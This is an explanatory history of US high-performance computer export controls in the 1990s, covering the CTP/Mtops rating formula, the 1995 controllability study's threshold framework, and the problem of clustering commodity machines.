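# Controllability studies of high-performance computers and the commodity clustering problem

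## How the United States measured and limited computer exports before 1995

High-performance computers (HPCs) are the fastest computers of their time. The United States has restricted their sale abroad since soon after the Second World War, because a machine that forecasts the weather can also help engineers refine a nuclear warhead. By the 1990s the restriction rested on a control threshold, a speed above which an exporter needed a government licence. The threshold kept going out of date as processors got faster, so officials began paying researchers to work out where it could sensibly be set. In these controllability studies, researchers asked how far governments and sellers could still track and restrict a computer of a given speed, at a cost they would accept. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) reports one such study, done for the Departments of Commerce and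 Defense, and opens with a history of the controls. The studies also had to deal with what is now called the commodity clustering problem, in which a buyer can network many mass-market computers, each far below the threshold, into a system that exceeds it.

### Licences, allies and the case for control

An export licence is a government's permission to ship particular goods to a particular place. In the early 1990s, American exporters of dual-use goods (goods with both civil and military uses) dealt with two kinds of licence from the Department of Commerce. A general licence was a standing permission to ship a whole class of goods to listed countries without applying, while a validated licence required an application. Sales of machines classed as "supercomputers" could also carry security safeguards, such as round-the-clock surveillance, audits of the machine's activity or limits on who could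 get near it.

The official reasons for controlling computer exports hardly changed over the decades. According to Goodman and colleagues, the White House press secretary named nuclear weapons and missiles in June 1991, and President George H. W. Bush added codebreaking, strategic defence and anti-submarine warfare in March 1992. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for Congress, point out that the designers of the first atomic weapons used slide rules. Fast computers matter more for later, more sophisticated warheads, and a good simulation of a nuclear explosion needs data from real tests, which few countries have. On that account, denying a country computers could slow the refinement of its arsenal but would do little to prevent a first bomb.

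An American export limit would have no effect if another country sold the same machine. From 1949 the United States and its allies kept a common list of restricted goods through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris and could stop an export from any member state to the Eastern bloc. CoCom lasted until 1994, when its members could no longer agree on which countries to restrict. By the early 1980s Japanese firms had begun to build supercomputers that rivalled American ones, so in 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate their supercomputer sales, including sales to the non-communist countries that CoCom did not cover.

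The system worked for the biggest machines, largely because they were hard to smuggle. Goodman and colleagues knew of few Cold War cases in which a restricted country covertly obtained and used a Western HPC. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991), written by an expert group that Goodman chaired, described supercomputers as "high-walls" products because manufacturers built them by the tens or hundreds, could identify each by serial number, and often stayed involved in service and upgrades for the life of the machine.

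Personal computers were the opposite case. The subpanel proposed to classify a computer as a commodity, and stop controlling it, once it met six of eight tests. These included a million units produced, a price below $25,000, a volume under one cubic metre and at least two source countries outside CoCom. The subpanel cited PCs with Intel's 80286 chip as a product that had become a commodity. The Commerce Department had already made early PCs such as the IBM PC-XT freely exportable in January 1985, and CoCom released many more commodity products in June 1990. Graphics workstations and other small, powerful machines remained a difficult middle category, because they sold in numbers too low for a commodity but were too portable to contain.

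### From 100 Mflops to 1,500 Mtops

For its first seven years, the arrangement with Japan had no published definition of a supercomputer. The two governments kept a list of the ten or so fastest models, and Commerce settled terms informally with the few firms that made them. A new model came under control when it exceeded 100 Mflops, or 100 million floating-point operations (the arithmetic used in most scientific calculation) per second. Manufacturers could not read the terms of the accord, and they came to suspect that licensing decisions were arbitrary and that their Japanese rivals had an easier time.

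In 1988 Congress passed a trade act that required a public definition of a supercomputer. That December the Commerce Department proposed a threshold of 160 Mflops, the theoretical peak of the Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s. Industry thought this was too low. In January 1990 the department instead proposed three thresholds, at 100, 150 and 300 Mflops, which would trigger different levels of safeguards depending mainly on the destination. It finalized neither proposal because the accord with Japan had to be renegotiated first.

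Between March and June 1991, the United States and Japan agreed on a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops). The unit came from a rating method that CoCom had adopted a year earlier, and for scientific machines it is roughly equivalent to Mflops. Safeguards were now divided into five tiers. Exports between the United States and Japan required none, while exports to a country such as Iran would probably be refused.

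Within two years, workstation makers were selling machines that legally counted as supercomputers. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee challenged him to lift the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. In September the administration proposed a limit of 2,000 Mtops. According to a trade report of the time, Tech Insider's *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*, industry lobbyists had sought exactly that figure during six weeks of meetings with officials. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that Japan protested and would go no higher than 1,500 Mtops.

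The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) raised the supercomputer threshold in American law to the agreed 1,500 Mtops from 24 February 1994, and noted that the United States was still seeking 2,000. The rule also raised the lower licensing limits. Exporters could now ship computers of up to 260 Mtops to most of the world under a general licence, and up to 1,000 Mtops to a narrower group of countries (500 where there was a nuclear proliferation concern). China was outside that narrower group, so selling a computer above 260 Mtops there still required a licence application, even if the computer was no longer classed as a supercomputer.

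These numbers seem to rest on little or no analysis of military need. The 160 came from an old Cray computer, the 2,000 from what the industry asked for, and the 1,500 from what the Japanese government would accept.

### Four ways to build a fast computer

The early definitions suited a time when nearly all supercomputers had the same design. By 1995 there were four designs, which differed mainly in how the processors got their data.

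A *vector machine*, such as the classic Crays, has custom-built processors that apply one operation to a whole row of numbers. The processors do the work in stages, and *High Performance Computers*, by the Select Committee of the United States House of Representatives, compares this to an assembly line.

A *symmetric multiprocessor* (SMP) has several processors that share one memory. A single operating system manages them all, which makes the machine easy to program. On most models, the owner can add speed by switching the machine off and plugging in another processor board. Most SMPs in 1995 had between 4 and 16 processors, though the Cray CS6400 could take 64. The shared memory is the bottleneck because every processor has to go through it.

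In a *massively parallel machine*, each processor or small group of processors has its own memory, and a purpose-built network connects hundreds or thousands of them. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Brief History* lists two early machines with many more, the Goodyear MPP of the 1980s, with 16,384 very simple processing elements, and the Connection Machine, with 65,536. By the mid-1990s, builders preferred fewer, more powerful chips, generally taken from workstations. Massively parallel machines can grow much larger than SMPs, but programmers must divide up the data as well as the work, and often have to rewrite their software.

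A *cluster* is a group of computers, each able to work alone, connected by an ordinary network such as Ethernet. Software assigns tasks to the computers and passes messages between them. Some of this software was already available for free on the internet in 1995.

A cluster differs from a massively parallel machine in its interconnect, the links that carry data between processors. An interconnect is described by its bandwidth, the amount of data it carries per second, and its latency, the delay before a message arrives. If a processor that performs 100 million operations per second needs a megabyte of data from its neighbour, the transfer takes 0.08 seconds over a network of 100 megabits per second, a good one for the time. The processor could have performed eight million operations in that time. Latency matters most when messages are small. If each message takes a millisecond to arrive,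 the processor could have performed 100,000 operations while waiting for a single number.

Goodman and colleagues rated the networks of workstation clusters ten to a hundred times worse on both measures than the interconnects of tightly coupled machines. This mattered little for image analysis, because each computer could work on its own piece and send back the results at the end. Clusters were not competitive with vector machines for weather prediction, because every patch of atmosphere depends on the patches around it.

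### Rating a machine in Mtops

The legal measure, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), took some account of these differences. CTP is a computer's peak speed, which the exporter calculates from the hardware specifications without running a program. The full instructions are in the 2001 edition of *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the US Commerce Control List, and have the same three steps as the 1994 rule.

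The exporter starts with each computing element, typically one arithmetic unit, and finds its rate *R*. For floating-point work this is

$$R = \max\left(\frac{1}{t_{add}}, \frac{1}{t_{mult}}\right)$$

where *t* is the time in microseconds for one addition or one multiplication. (For whole-number arithmetic the rate is a third of the additions per microsecond.) A unit that can add and multiply in the same clock cycle counts as two elements.

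Next comes an adjustment for word length *WL*, the number of bits in the numbers that the element handles. It gives the element's theoretical performance, *TP*:

$$TP = R \times \left(\frac{1}{3} + \frac{WL}{96}\right)$$

At 64 bits the bracket equals 1, and at 32 bits it equals two thirds.

Finally the exporter adds the elements together, fastest first, with a discount on every element after the first:

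$$CTP = TP_1 + C_2 TP_2 + \dots + C_n TP_n$$

If the elements share a memory, each *C* is 0.75. If they have separate memories and purpose-built data channels, the discount deepens as the machine grows:

| Element | Coefficient *C* |
|---|---|
| 2nd to 32nd | 0.75 |
| 33rd to 64th | 0.60 |
| 65th to 256th | 0.45 |
| 257th and beyond | 0.30 |

Channels slower than 20 megabytes per second reduce the coefficient further, in proportion to their data rate. This reduction does not apply to the 2nd to 12th elements if they are individually faster than 50 Mtops.

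A hypothetical workstation has four processors that share one memory. Each runs at 100 MHz and completes one 64-bit floating-point operation per cycle. An operation therefore takes 0.01 microseconds, so *R* is 100. The word-length adjustment is 1, so each processor rates 100 Mtops, and the whole machine rates 100 + (3 × 0.75 × 100) = 325 Mtops. That rating made it a supercomputer under the export rules in force on 23 February 1994, but not under those in force the next day.

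For a massively parallel machine with 256 of the same processors and channels fast enough to avoid the extra penalty, the sum is 100 + (31 × 75) + (32 × 60) + (192 × 45), or 12,985 Mtops. That is about half of what plain addition would give, but still far above any threshold of the period.

If those 256 processors are instead in 256 separate desktop computers on an office network, the rating is 100 Mtops. Under a note in *Category 4*, exporters do not add up elements connected by a local area network, a wide area network or any link "implemented by software". The wording is from 2001, but the practice fits Goodman and colleagues' 1995 description of CTP as a metric for individual computer systems. The exclusion was reasonable because without it, any large office network would have been rated as a supercomputer. But it also meant that a cluster of uncontrolled machines had no legal rating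 as a cluster, however fast it ran.

Officials could stop parts made for building a supercomputer, but had much less control over ordinary parts that were good enough to use in one. Under the 1994 rule, a firm could not use the general licence for friendly countries if it knew that the buyer would use the goods to raise a computer's CTP to the supercomputer level. The 2001 list covers circuit boards designed to be combined to exceed the limit, and equipment that links computers at more than 1.25 gigabytes per second, but exempts the controllers that connect a computer to a network. The government dropped CTP in 2006. By then, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), it was difficult to calculate and had significant shortcomings in ranking computers.

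### A study in three months

In early 1995, an interagency working group chaired by the National Security Council ordered a study of how well the bilateral arrangement with Japan worked and what to change, to be finished before another round of talks later that year. One senior official at Commerce and one at Defense sponsored the study, and Commerce paid for it. Goodman, who held posts at Stanford and the University of Arizona, wrote it with Wolcott, who taught information systems in Nebraska, and Burkhart, who ran a consulting engineering firm in Virginia. Stanford's Center for International Security and Arms Control published the study, *Building on the Basics*, in November.

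Industry pressure was the other reason. According to the authors, the government tended to put off reviewing its thresholds until manufacturers' complaints had piled up, and then debated the thresholds without good data. The authors wanted a procedure that anyone could check and repeat every year, and they based it on three premises about military need, foreign capability and the feasibility of control.

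The researchers had about three months, from late April to late July. They interviewed people who ran military applications, drew on a Defense Department database of roughly 700 computing projects, collected figures from manufacturers and searched the open literature. They had no time to ask key people follow-up questions, and they expected some errors to remain. They gave clusters minimal attention and recommended a separate study of networked computers.

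## The framework: three premises and two bounds

Goodman and Wolcott had already tried to work out which computers a government could control. They wrote a paper with three Russian specialists for a joint meeting on dual-use technology, held by the American and Russian academies of sciences in December 1992. One of the specialists, Ivan Sofronov, headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory. In *High-Performance Computing*, Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) looked for ways to let Russian scientists use Western machines without helping the Russian military.

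The controllability studies examined the components of several fast computers and asked how easily a restricted country could get each one. Processors were impractical to control because manufacturers made the common ones in volumes of 100,000 or more, and a traveller could pack tens or hundreds of them in a suitcase. Custom parts were harder to obtain. Intel's iPSC/860, a massively parallel machine, used ordinary processors, memory and disks, but its processors exchanged data through routing chips that only Intel made. The software that ran a large parallel machine was perhaps the easiest part to protect, because makers kept the source code to themselves and nobody could move the software to other hardware without it.

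A cluster was much harder for officials to control. IBM was advertising that a cluster of its RS/6000 workstations had replaced a Cray supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory. The most controllable parts of that cluster were the workstations and their network boards, but there were already nearly 100,000 RS/6000s in the world.

The paper recommended that governments greatly reduce controls on any technology that had sold 100,000 units, unless there was a compelling reason to keep them. That rule is easy to apply, but officials could not use it to derive a speed limit. The 1995 study supplied a method for deriving one.

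### The premises

Goodman and colleagues argued that a computer export threshold makes sense only if three things are true:

1. **Military need.** Some problems of great importance to national security require high-performance computers. Without them, nobody can solve the problems, or can do so only in a severely degraded form.
2. **Foreign capability.** Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to work on these problems.
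3. **Feasibility of control.** The computers have features that let governments and sellers control them effectively, and countries of concern have no other source.

Denying a country fast computers is unjustified if there is no military need for them, because ordinary ones will do. It is also unjustified if no country of concern can use the results. For example, a country that can design an advanced fighter on a supercomputer gains little if it cannot build the aircraft. If control is not feasible, the policy may be entirely justified and still fail, because buyers can get around it at modest cost.

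According to the study, all three premises had held during the Cold War. It re-examined them for mid-1995, concentrating on military need and feasibility of control. It gave only a rough table of what selected foreign countries could do, and left the judgment of foreign capability to policymakers and intelligence agencies. GAO, Congress's audit office, objected in *Export Controls* (1998) that the government had asked for an assessment of foreign capability and did not get one. The study's principal author told GAO that the government did not collect the necessary data systematically.

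### Stalactites and the rising line

The premises describe a single moment, while computers improve every year. To add time to the analysis, the framework starts with the least computing power needed for each military application.

The answer often depends on a deadline. Someone trying to break a message encrypted with DES, then the standard cipher, may need the key within 24 hours. A slower computer would find the same key, but too late to be much use. An aircraft designer works much better with results that arrive overnight, and a missile detection system may need results within a fraction of a second.

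The studies charted each application as a "stalactite", placed at the year when someone first carried it out. The tip marks the minimum computing power the application requires, and it tends to drift down because better algorithms and software get the same result from less computing. Engineers usually respond to a faster computer by making the problem bigger, for instance with a finer grid, but the studies counted a much bigger problem as a new application with its own stalactite. Once someone has solved a problem of a given size on a given machine, anyone with a comparable machine and the right software can solve it again.

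Meanwhile, the performance of the best uncontrollable computer rises. Once it passes the tip of a stalactite, export controls can no longer keep anyone from getting the hardware for that application.

The study's example was the F-22 fighter. Its designers had to calculate how air flowed around the aircraft and how radar waves bounced off it, and find a shape that did well on both. They used a Cray Y-MP/2, rated at 958 Mtops. According to the study, they could probably have used an IBM 3090 mainframe, rated at 189 Mtops, but the Cray was more economical because slow runs leave expensive engineers idle. The best uncontrollable computers of mid-1995 were rated at more than 4,000 Mtops, so the line had passed this stalactite long before.

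The exact position of the tip is less certain than the example suggests. The authors also write that no one could have designed an aircraft like the F-22 without high-performance computing, because less powerful machines could not run the detailed three-dimensional simulations at all. This is hard to reconcile with their remark about the IBM mainframe. The conclusion holds either way, since even the Cray was far below the line.

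New stalactites also appear. One team working on a later strike aircraft believed it needed at least an Intel machine rated at 3,485 Mtops, more than three times the rating of the F-22's Cray. By 1995 that rating was also below the line.

### The valid range

The stalactites and the rising line together give a range of workable thresholds. The authors describe it in words, but it is easy to put into symbols. Let *U* be the performance of the best uncontrollable computer, and *F* that of the best computer already in use in countries of concern. (*F* leaves out individual machines that operate under a security safeguard plan.) The lower bound is whichever is greater:

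$$L = \max(U, F)$$

By 1995, Russian, Chinese and Indian machines had fallen behind uncontrollable Western ones, so in practice *L* equaled *U*. The study's market survey put that shared value at about 4,200 Mtops.

Let *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on be the minimum requirements of the important military applications. The upper bound is the lowest of these that is still above *L*:

$$H = \min\{a_i : a_i > L\}$$

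In 1995 the least demanding application that controls could still protect needed roughly 7,000 Mtops. The most powerful computers on the market exceeded 100,000 Mtops, so a government could in principle enforce a threshold anywhere between 4,200 and 100,000. But only a threshold between 4,200 and 7,000 would protect every such application.

The authors argued that a threshold below *L* does more harm than having none, because government and industry spend money on a rule that fails, and the failure discredits other controls. They also warned against setting the threshold among the many competing makers' workstations, whose performance curves tangled like "spaghetti". An owner could often upgrade a machine from just below such a threshold to above it without changing what kind of machine it was. CTP ratings are also too crude to separate computers that differ by only tens of per cent, since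 better software can make up the difference.

The authors saw three ways to choose a threshold within the valid range. A government that wants to control everything it can will set the threshold at *L*, whatever the military applications require. A government that cares only about protecting applications can set it as high as just below *H*. The two approaches give the same threshold if *H* is close to *L*.

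The remaining approach weighs security against sales and may lead to a threshold above *H*. If there is a large market for computers just above *L* but only a handful of military applications, the extra exports might justify giving up those applications. Further up, there may be many applications and few customers, so raising the threshold past them would sacrifice a lot of security for very little trade. Ideally, the threshold sits above a hump in the distribution of computers sold and below a hump in the distribution of applications. The authors admitted that such a point may not exist. They also cautioned that the number of installed computers is an imperfect guide to future sales, because demand can jump when prices fall.

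### The options in 1995

The threshold in force was still 1,500 Mtops, so even the most cautious option would nearly triple it. The authors considered four ranges.

| Threshold (Mtops) | Applications given up | The authors' view |
|---|---|---|
| 4,200–5,000 | None that controls could still protect | Marginal in 1995, soon obsolete |
| 5,000–7,000 | Very few | Viable through 1996 if set at 7,000 |
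| 7,000–10,000 | Acoustic sensor development, radar imaging, shipboard infrared search and tracking | Little compelling reason to choose it |
| 10,000–15,000 | Also military weather prediction, unmanned aircraft, and simulation of nuclear blasts by countries with test data | A significant loss, and unnecessary in the near future |

The lowest range follows the principle of controlling whatever one can. Its weakness was that the lower bound, *L*, would keep rising. The authors projected it at about 4,800 Mtops in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. They also expected constant arguments that a small cluster of powerful workstations could do the same work as a single machine of this speed. They thought the range might still suit a government that wanted only a trigger for closer review of individual sales.

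A threshold of 7,000 would give up hardly any applications beyond those already lost at 4,000, and it would last longer. It would do little for exporters at first, because manufacturers had sold only several tens of machines at this level, for millions of dollars each, although the study projected that the price would fall below a million within one to three years. The best argument for 7,000 was therefore its durability. The study recommended that the government set the threshold near one bound or the other, depending on how cautious it wanted to be.

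Losses began to grow above 7,000. The authors thought the rising lower bound would eventually force the threshold past that level anyway, but they saw no reason to raise it that far early.

The framework assumes that a new workstation-class machine is controllable for two years after its introduction, while an installed base and a second-hand market build up. The authors acknowledged that the period might be one year for some models, because makers often achieve 70 to 90 per cent of a model's lifetime sales in the first two years. They concluded that even with the shorter period, a limit of 7,000 would last until the end of 1996 or early 1997. That looks optimistic, because moving their projections forward by a year puts the lower bound at 7,600 in 1996, already above the limit.

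The minimum requirements were also uncertain, because they were based on American practice. Scientists with poor hardware may develop methods that need less computing power, and the 1992 paper's Russian co-authors believed that their country had done so very successfully for its high-priority applications. If they were right, some applications had lower minimum requirements in Russia than in the United States, and the computers needed for them were easier to get than the study implied.

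The authors wanted annual reviews because few detailed projections would stay accurate for much more than a year. Updating the lower bound would be easy, since most of the information was in sales literature and the trade press. Updating the applications would take more work. The authors suggested that those who most wanted looser controls could take on some of the work and cost of proving that a given application had fallen below the lower bound.

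### How the regime could collapse

The framework also shows how a control regime could stop working altogether. One possibility is that countries with the necessary expertise cease to be a concern, which the authors considered outside their subject.

Another possibility is that uncontrollable computers become powerful enough for every existing application and no more demanding ones appear. Budgets could bring this about even if technology did not, since many military users would rather buy several cost-effective machines than the single most powerful one. If the applications they run suit cost-effective machines, export controls have little left to protect, because such machines are often uncontrollable or comparable to uncontrollable ones.

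In the most important scenario for the clustering problem, the best uncontrollable computer becomes as powerful as the best computer of any kind. The authors thought this could happen if the industry stopped building powerful machines from proprietary technology and turned to "basically uncontrollable building blocks that can be combined in powerful configurations". A buyer could then reach almost any speed by acquiring more blocks, so *L* would depend on how many blocks the buyer could afford and connect. A threshold for individual machines would no longer separate those who had a supercomputer from those who did not.

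By 1995 the industry had gone part of the way, since most massively parallel machines already ran on workstation chips. The largest machines remained controllable because of everything around the processors. They needed specialized technology and the maker's experts to install and run them, they cost more than $10 million, and they sold in small numbers, from single units to tens. These factors suggest that the feasibility of control now depended on interconnects, software and service. The authors saw that the distinction between a network of computers and an integrated parallel machine was blurring, but they did not think the field was mature, particularly for speeding up a single program.

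A regime can also weaken while its premises remain formally true. A single important application above the lower bound satisfies the premise of military need, even if hundreds of others have dropped below it. The authors conjectured that uncontrollable computers could already handle most national security applications, or would by the end of the decade. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, the 1998 follow-up to the study, concludes that controls were still viable but "much weaker than in the past". It was getting hard to find an application that strongly satisfied all three premises, which meant it had to be extremely important, likely to be pursued effectively by a country of concern, and practical only on controllable computers.

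### Tolerable cost

The lower bound depends on a judgment about how much cost is tolerable, as well as on facts about the computer market. Goodman and colleagues conceded that "tolerable" was subjective and that controllability was a matter of degree. They never worked out the cost, and GAO made this omission one of its main criticisms.

They also noted that the tolerable cost depends partly on how dangerous an unwanted export would be. If a computer could help an enemy find American submarines, it may be worth paying inspectors to visit every buyer, so a machine that seemed uncontrollable could be controlled, though at high expense. This is awkward for the framework, because the lower bound cannot be completely settled until someone has looked at the military stakes.

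Officials argued about this order at a September 1998 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). William Reinsch of the Commerce Department acknowledged that the administration had first asked what it could control and only then considered national security. GAO wanted the reverse. Reinsch replied that anyone could design nuclear weapons on an office PC, so selling PCs obviously harmed security, but the government could not do much about it.

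He was surely right about PCs, which no plausible budget could control. His argument is weaker for machines that had sold in the hundreds or low thousands, because a government could reasonably be willing to spend more on preventing a leak of those machines if the leak would do more harm.

### One number for every use

The framework compares computers with applications on a single scale, so it works only if CTP is a fair measure of usefulness. The 1992 paper had already raised doubts about this. Besides the delays in moving data, it noted that an improved compiler (the software that translates a program into machine instructions) could sometimes double a program's speed on the same hardware.

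The 1995 study went further, arguing that CTP did its job about as well as any single measure could, but that the problem was using one measure for everything. Under CTP, two machines with the same rating count as equally good for every task. The rating also leaves out memory, most aspects of communication between processors, the speed of data exchange with outside devices, physical size, robustness, reliability and the ability to guarantee an answer by a deadline. When NASA moved a set of test programs to workstations, slightly over half were too big to run on any of them. A refrigerator-sized computer with an excellent rating may be too large to use in a small aircraft.

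The problem was clearest with clusters. The study called a cluster's lack of a CTP rating a technicality that avoided the underlying question, and used symmetric multiprocessors to set the lower bound instead. A tightly coupled machine can generally do whatever a cluster of equal theoretical speed can do, but the cluster often can't do everything the tightly coupled machine can. If clusters had set the bound, the government would have released integrated machines far more useful than anything a buyer could assemble from workstations. However, the chosen bound understated what a buyer could do with a cluster on suitable applications.

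The longer-term proposal was to start from the applications. The government would list those it most wanted to keep from countries of concern, then ask whether someone could carry out each one on uncontrollable equipment at a comparable cost, including the cost of programming. If so, the application would come off the list. If it could be done only with great effort and uncertainty, the application would stay, because controls would still give the United States an advantage.

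The resulting list might not follow the CTP scale at all. An application that needed very high total speed could come off the list because it divided easily among separate computers, and one that needed much less speed could stay on because it required a compact machine that responded in real time. Exporters would compare a computer with the combined requirements of the listed applications, and a very fast machine might not be controlled if it had too little memory.

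A test based on eight or so properties would have met the objection to a single number, but it would have lost CTP's main advantage, which was that an exporter could calculate it from a specification sheet. The authors wanted the new test to be just as easy to use but did not say how to weigh the properties against each other. They also lacked the data to draw up the list. The Defense Department's records mostly showed which computers its projects used and which ones they hoped to buy, and seldom showed the minimum they needed.

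## Market surveys: finding the most powerful uncontrollable computer

The lower bound was easier to estimate than the upper bound because it depended on what computer makers sold rather than on what weapons designers did. Goodman and colleagues supplemented the makers' figures and the trade press with the Top500, a public list of the 500 most powerful computers installed worldwide. They could not check every entry, but they compared the key ones with original sources and corrected errors. They had no count of the computers that had leaked to restricted countries, so they used how makers built and sold each kind of machine to judge whether anyone could keep track of it.

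### The six factors

In the controllability studies, six factors make a computer easier or harder to control: its size, age, scalability, number of units in the field, dealer network and entry price.

Size matters because a small machine is easier to move. The largest computers needed liquid cooling and special power supplies, while a rack-sized or desktop machine could run without a purpose-built room.

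A computer's age affects its controllability because old computers are resold. One maker of high-end machines said that customers removed half of them within four years of installation, and nearly all within eight to ten. Models that makers replaced every year or two had a large second-hand market two or three years after their introduction. By then the maker might no longer have a record of where a given machine was or who was using it.

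A maker can easily keep track of a dozen machines, but not tens of thousands. Companies kept customer databases, but above a certain number of units, it cost too much to keep checking them. The companies' estimates of that number ranged from about 200 to several thousand, and many middling products fell within that range. Because the industry wanted looser controls, it had little reason to overstate how many machines it could track.

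How much a maker knows about where its computers end up depends on how it sells them. Makers of the largest machines, such as Cray and Intel, usually sold directly to the customer. Workstation makers relied on dealers, resellers and firms that built the computers into larger systems. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold all its models this way and dealt directly only with large corporate accounts. If a dealer bought in bulk, the maker might not know which machine went to which customer. Sellers of larger systems had to confirm the end user of every sale, but the authors thought this only partly solved the problem.

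A model's entry price, the price of its smallest version, largely determines how many units the maker can sell. The controllability studies put an important dividing line at about half a million dollars, because many universities and corporate departments could afford a machine below that price and had the authority to buy it. The market was larger still for machines that started at $100,000 to $200,000.

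Scalability, the ability to add processors and memory to a machine, weakened the existing controls the most. Makers relied on their service engineers to keep track of machines in the field. If owners could upgrade a machine themselves, the maker might never learn that it had become a supercomputer.

The study gave no weights for the six factors and few cut-off points. Its conclusion is therefore a structured judgment, and another team could have drawn the line elsewhere from the same data.

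### From two processors to eighteen

In March 1994, a Silicon Graphics PowerChallenge cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with the full 18. Because the machine was scalable, a buyer could start at the entry price and add processor boards later, at an average of about $67,000 per processor if the list prices are a guide.

A machine's legal status depends on its CTP rating. If each processor counts as one element, two processors that share memory rate 1.75 times as much as one, and 18 rate 1 + (17 × 0.75) = 13.75 times as much. Upgrading from two processors to 18 therefore multiplies the rating by almost eight.

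If a full 18-processor machine rates 4,200 Mtops, the study's lower bound for 1995, then each processor rates about 305 Mtops and the two-processor version about 530. A buyer could have bought a machine with up to six processors, rated at about 1,450 Mtops, without reaching the 1,500 Mtops that legally made it a supercomputer. The buyer could then have added the other twelve processors as boards. The rules restricted a seller who knew about such a plan, but a seller might well not have known.

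Goodman and colleagues concluded that the main barrier to high performance in such cases was "financial, not technical". A government that limited what makers could ship limited the size of the first purchase, but had much less influence over the machine's size a year later.

### Why shared-memory servers set the bound

The study named the Cray CS6400 and the Silicon Graphics Challenge series as the most powerful uncontrollable computers of mid-1995. All of them were SMPs, as was the PowerChallenge.

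SMPs had become powerful very quickly. Silicon Graphics introduced the first multiprocessor workstation in 1988, and Sun followed in 1992. By 1995 every workstation maker sold one, and the performance of these systems had grown an estimated hundredfold in three years. Most of the demand came from businesses, which were buying SMPs to replace mainframes for jobs such as transaction processing. Sales of parallel computers and high-end SMPs reached $2.5 billion in 1994, and sales of SMPs and small massively parallel machines were growing by more than 40 per cent a year. One industry analyst thought that an SMP suited 90 per cent of commercial installations better than a massively parallel machine did.

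Businesses wanted computers that were compact, cheap to start with, easy to expand and able to run for years with little help from the maker. These qualities also made the computers harder to control. When controls work, a restricted buyer pays more, waits longer, goes without support and risks getting caught. According to the studies, someone who evaded the controls on an SMP would probably not suffer much from these problems.

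The other candidates for the lower bound were either easier to control, like large massively parallel machines, or less useful, like clusters and Indian or Chinese computers.

In mid-1995, the case for calling these SMPs uncontrollable depended more on upgrades than on lost machines. Silicon Graphics had sold several thousand Challenge chassis, the cabinets that hold the processor boards. The company and Cray were both confident that they still knew where nearly all their chassis were, but they could not know how many processors each one contained.

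The bound also assumed that a buyer would fill the chassis with processors. A Challenge could hold 36, far more than most SMP owners installed. Using the maximum makes sense for an export limit, since a determined buyer could reach it. But it probably overstates how much useful work the machine could do, because the CTP formula counts the last processor as much as the second even though they all compete for the same memory. The study also criticized debates in which people cited the largest system a vendor offered, when the largest one installed might be a quarter of that size.

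### The two-year lag

The study's projections rest on its assumption that a new model stays controllable for about two years, roughly the time before the maker of a high-end multiprocessor workstation replaced it. If *S*(*t*) is the rating of the most powerful SMP on the market in year *t*, the lower bound in that year is

$$L(t) = S(t-2)$$

This made the near-term projections safer than most technology forecasts, although the lag itself was uncertain. The machines that would set the bound in 1997 were already coming onto the market in 1995, so their ratings were available.

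A lag of one year moves every figure forward by a year:

| Year | Lower bound with a two-year lag (Mtops) | Lower bound with a one-year lag (Mtops) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | 4,800 |
| 1996 | 4,800 | 7,600 |
| 1997 | 7,600 | Depends on machines introduced in 1996 |

The choice of lag makes little difference in 1995, but in 1996 the shorter lag raises the bound by more than half. With that lag, a threshold of 5,000 would have been obsolete within months of the study's publication. The study's sales data were not enough to determine which lag was right, because they measured how fast makers sold their machines, not when makers lost track of them.

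The summary gives rounded bounds of 4,000–5,000 Mtops for mid-1995 and about 7,500 for late 1996 or 1997, with the bound expected to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The last figure was a real forecast, because the machines that would set the bound in 1999 did not yet exist.

In June 1995, about 250 of the computers on the Top500 list of the world's leading installations were faster than the bound of 4,200 Mtops, so the bound was close to the list's median. A buyer could therefore match the speed of about half the listed computers with a machine that nobody could effectively control. The authors expected the bound to stay near the median for at least another two years.

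### How the forecasts held up

The best check on the 1997 forecast comes from the Commerce Department. *Testimony of William A. Reinsch* (Reinsch, 1998), given to the Senate, includes a rough count of how many computers of each speed had been sold and reports that American makers exported about half of what they built.

| Rating (Mtops) | Computers sold by September 1998 |
|---|---|
| Up to 400 | Millions |
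| 400–1,000 | Tens of thousands |
| 1,000–5,000 | Thousands |
| 5,000–10,000 | A few thousand |
| Above 10,000 | Some hundreds |

The forecast of 7,500 MTOPS looks plausible because it falls in a band where makers had sold a few thousand machines, roughly the number at which companies said they would lose track of them. This evidence is not conclusive, because the band combines the sales of all makers and each had fewer machines to track. Reinsch thought the government could not keep weapons organisations in countries of concern from secretly obtaining computers "much below 10,000 MTOPS". His view agrees with the study, but he was also defending a policy that relied on it.

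Officials claimed a more definite success for the study than their evidence supports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security) announced in 1998 that the study had correctly predicted wide availability of computers above 2,000 Mtops by 1997. But in 1995 the study had put the bound at twice that level, so 2,000 Mtops was a much easier test than its own estimate. Reinsch's remarks about the second-hand trade have the same weakness. He said that buyers could freely find machines "well above 2000 MTOPS" on the world market, and could order some of them over the internet, but he gave no such evidence for machines of 7,500 Mtops.

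If the forecast for the end of the decade was wrong, it was probably too low. It implied that the bound would double about every 28 months, while Reinsch put the doubling time for chips at 18 months. He testified that manufacturers were producing tens of thousands of chips rated at about 1,800 Mtops in August 1998. A shared-memory computer with 12 of them would rate 1,800 × (1 + 11 × 0.75), or 16,650 Mtops. DEC's servers could hold at most 12 processors in 1995, and other makers' servers could already hold many more. If such a machine shipped in 1998, it would become uncontrollable in 2000, after the two-year lag.

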